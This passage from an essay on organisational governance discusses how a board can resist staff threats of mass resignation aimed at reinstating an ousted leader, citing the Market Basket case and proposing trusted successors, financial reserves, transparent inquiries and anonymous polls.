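An obvious objection is that staff and leaders can do the same calculation. If they learn that the directors assume only half of those who threaten to leave will go, they know that the board will give way once more than 80% of the staff sign a letter, because it will then expect more than 40% to leave. Signing is easy, so a popular leader can survive by organising signatures. Workers without rare skills can use such tactics too. Rebecca Kolins Givan, a Rutgers labour scholar, pointed in the Rutgers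 article to Market Basket, an American supermarket chain whose ousted president got his job back in 2014 after weeks of protests by employees and customers.

If yielding makes later leaders worry less about the board, it may do harm that the example leaves out. If that harm exceeds five points, keeping the leader is worth less than 55, and the board should stand firm even in the first row of the table. Nobody knows how large the harm is. Directors can't solve the problem by promising never to yield, because they must keep using their judgment, and staff might not believe them.

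The rules that best meet the objection reduce the number of people who would actually leave. If a trusted successor and secure pay would keep 70% of the staff, the directors have good reason to hold to their decision even if everyone signs a letter threatening to leave. The leader then gains less from organising one. Financial reserves similarly weaken threats by funders.

If an inquiry lets staff see the evidence and know that the leader had a chance to answer it, they have less reason to assume that the directors acted on a whim. The directors can also say what would change their minds, such as proof that a document was false, so that people with relevant information can present it instead of threatening to leave.

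Staff seats and a liaison help directors learn about discontent early, prevent some disputes, and better estimate how many people mean what they say. But they may also help the leader's supporters learn how the directors are thinking, and they don't meet the objection on their own.

An anonymous poll by an outside firm would improve that estimate further. The firm should ask employees whether they would stay under the named successor, not only whether they want the old leader back. Employees could still exaggerate if they knew the board would act on the result. A lab could reduce that temptation by asking about a change of leader in its annual survey, when no decision depends on the answer. In a dispute, the directors could then compare the letter with several years of answers given in calmer times.
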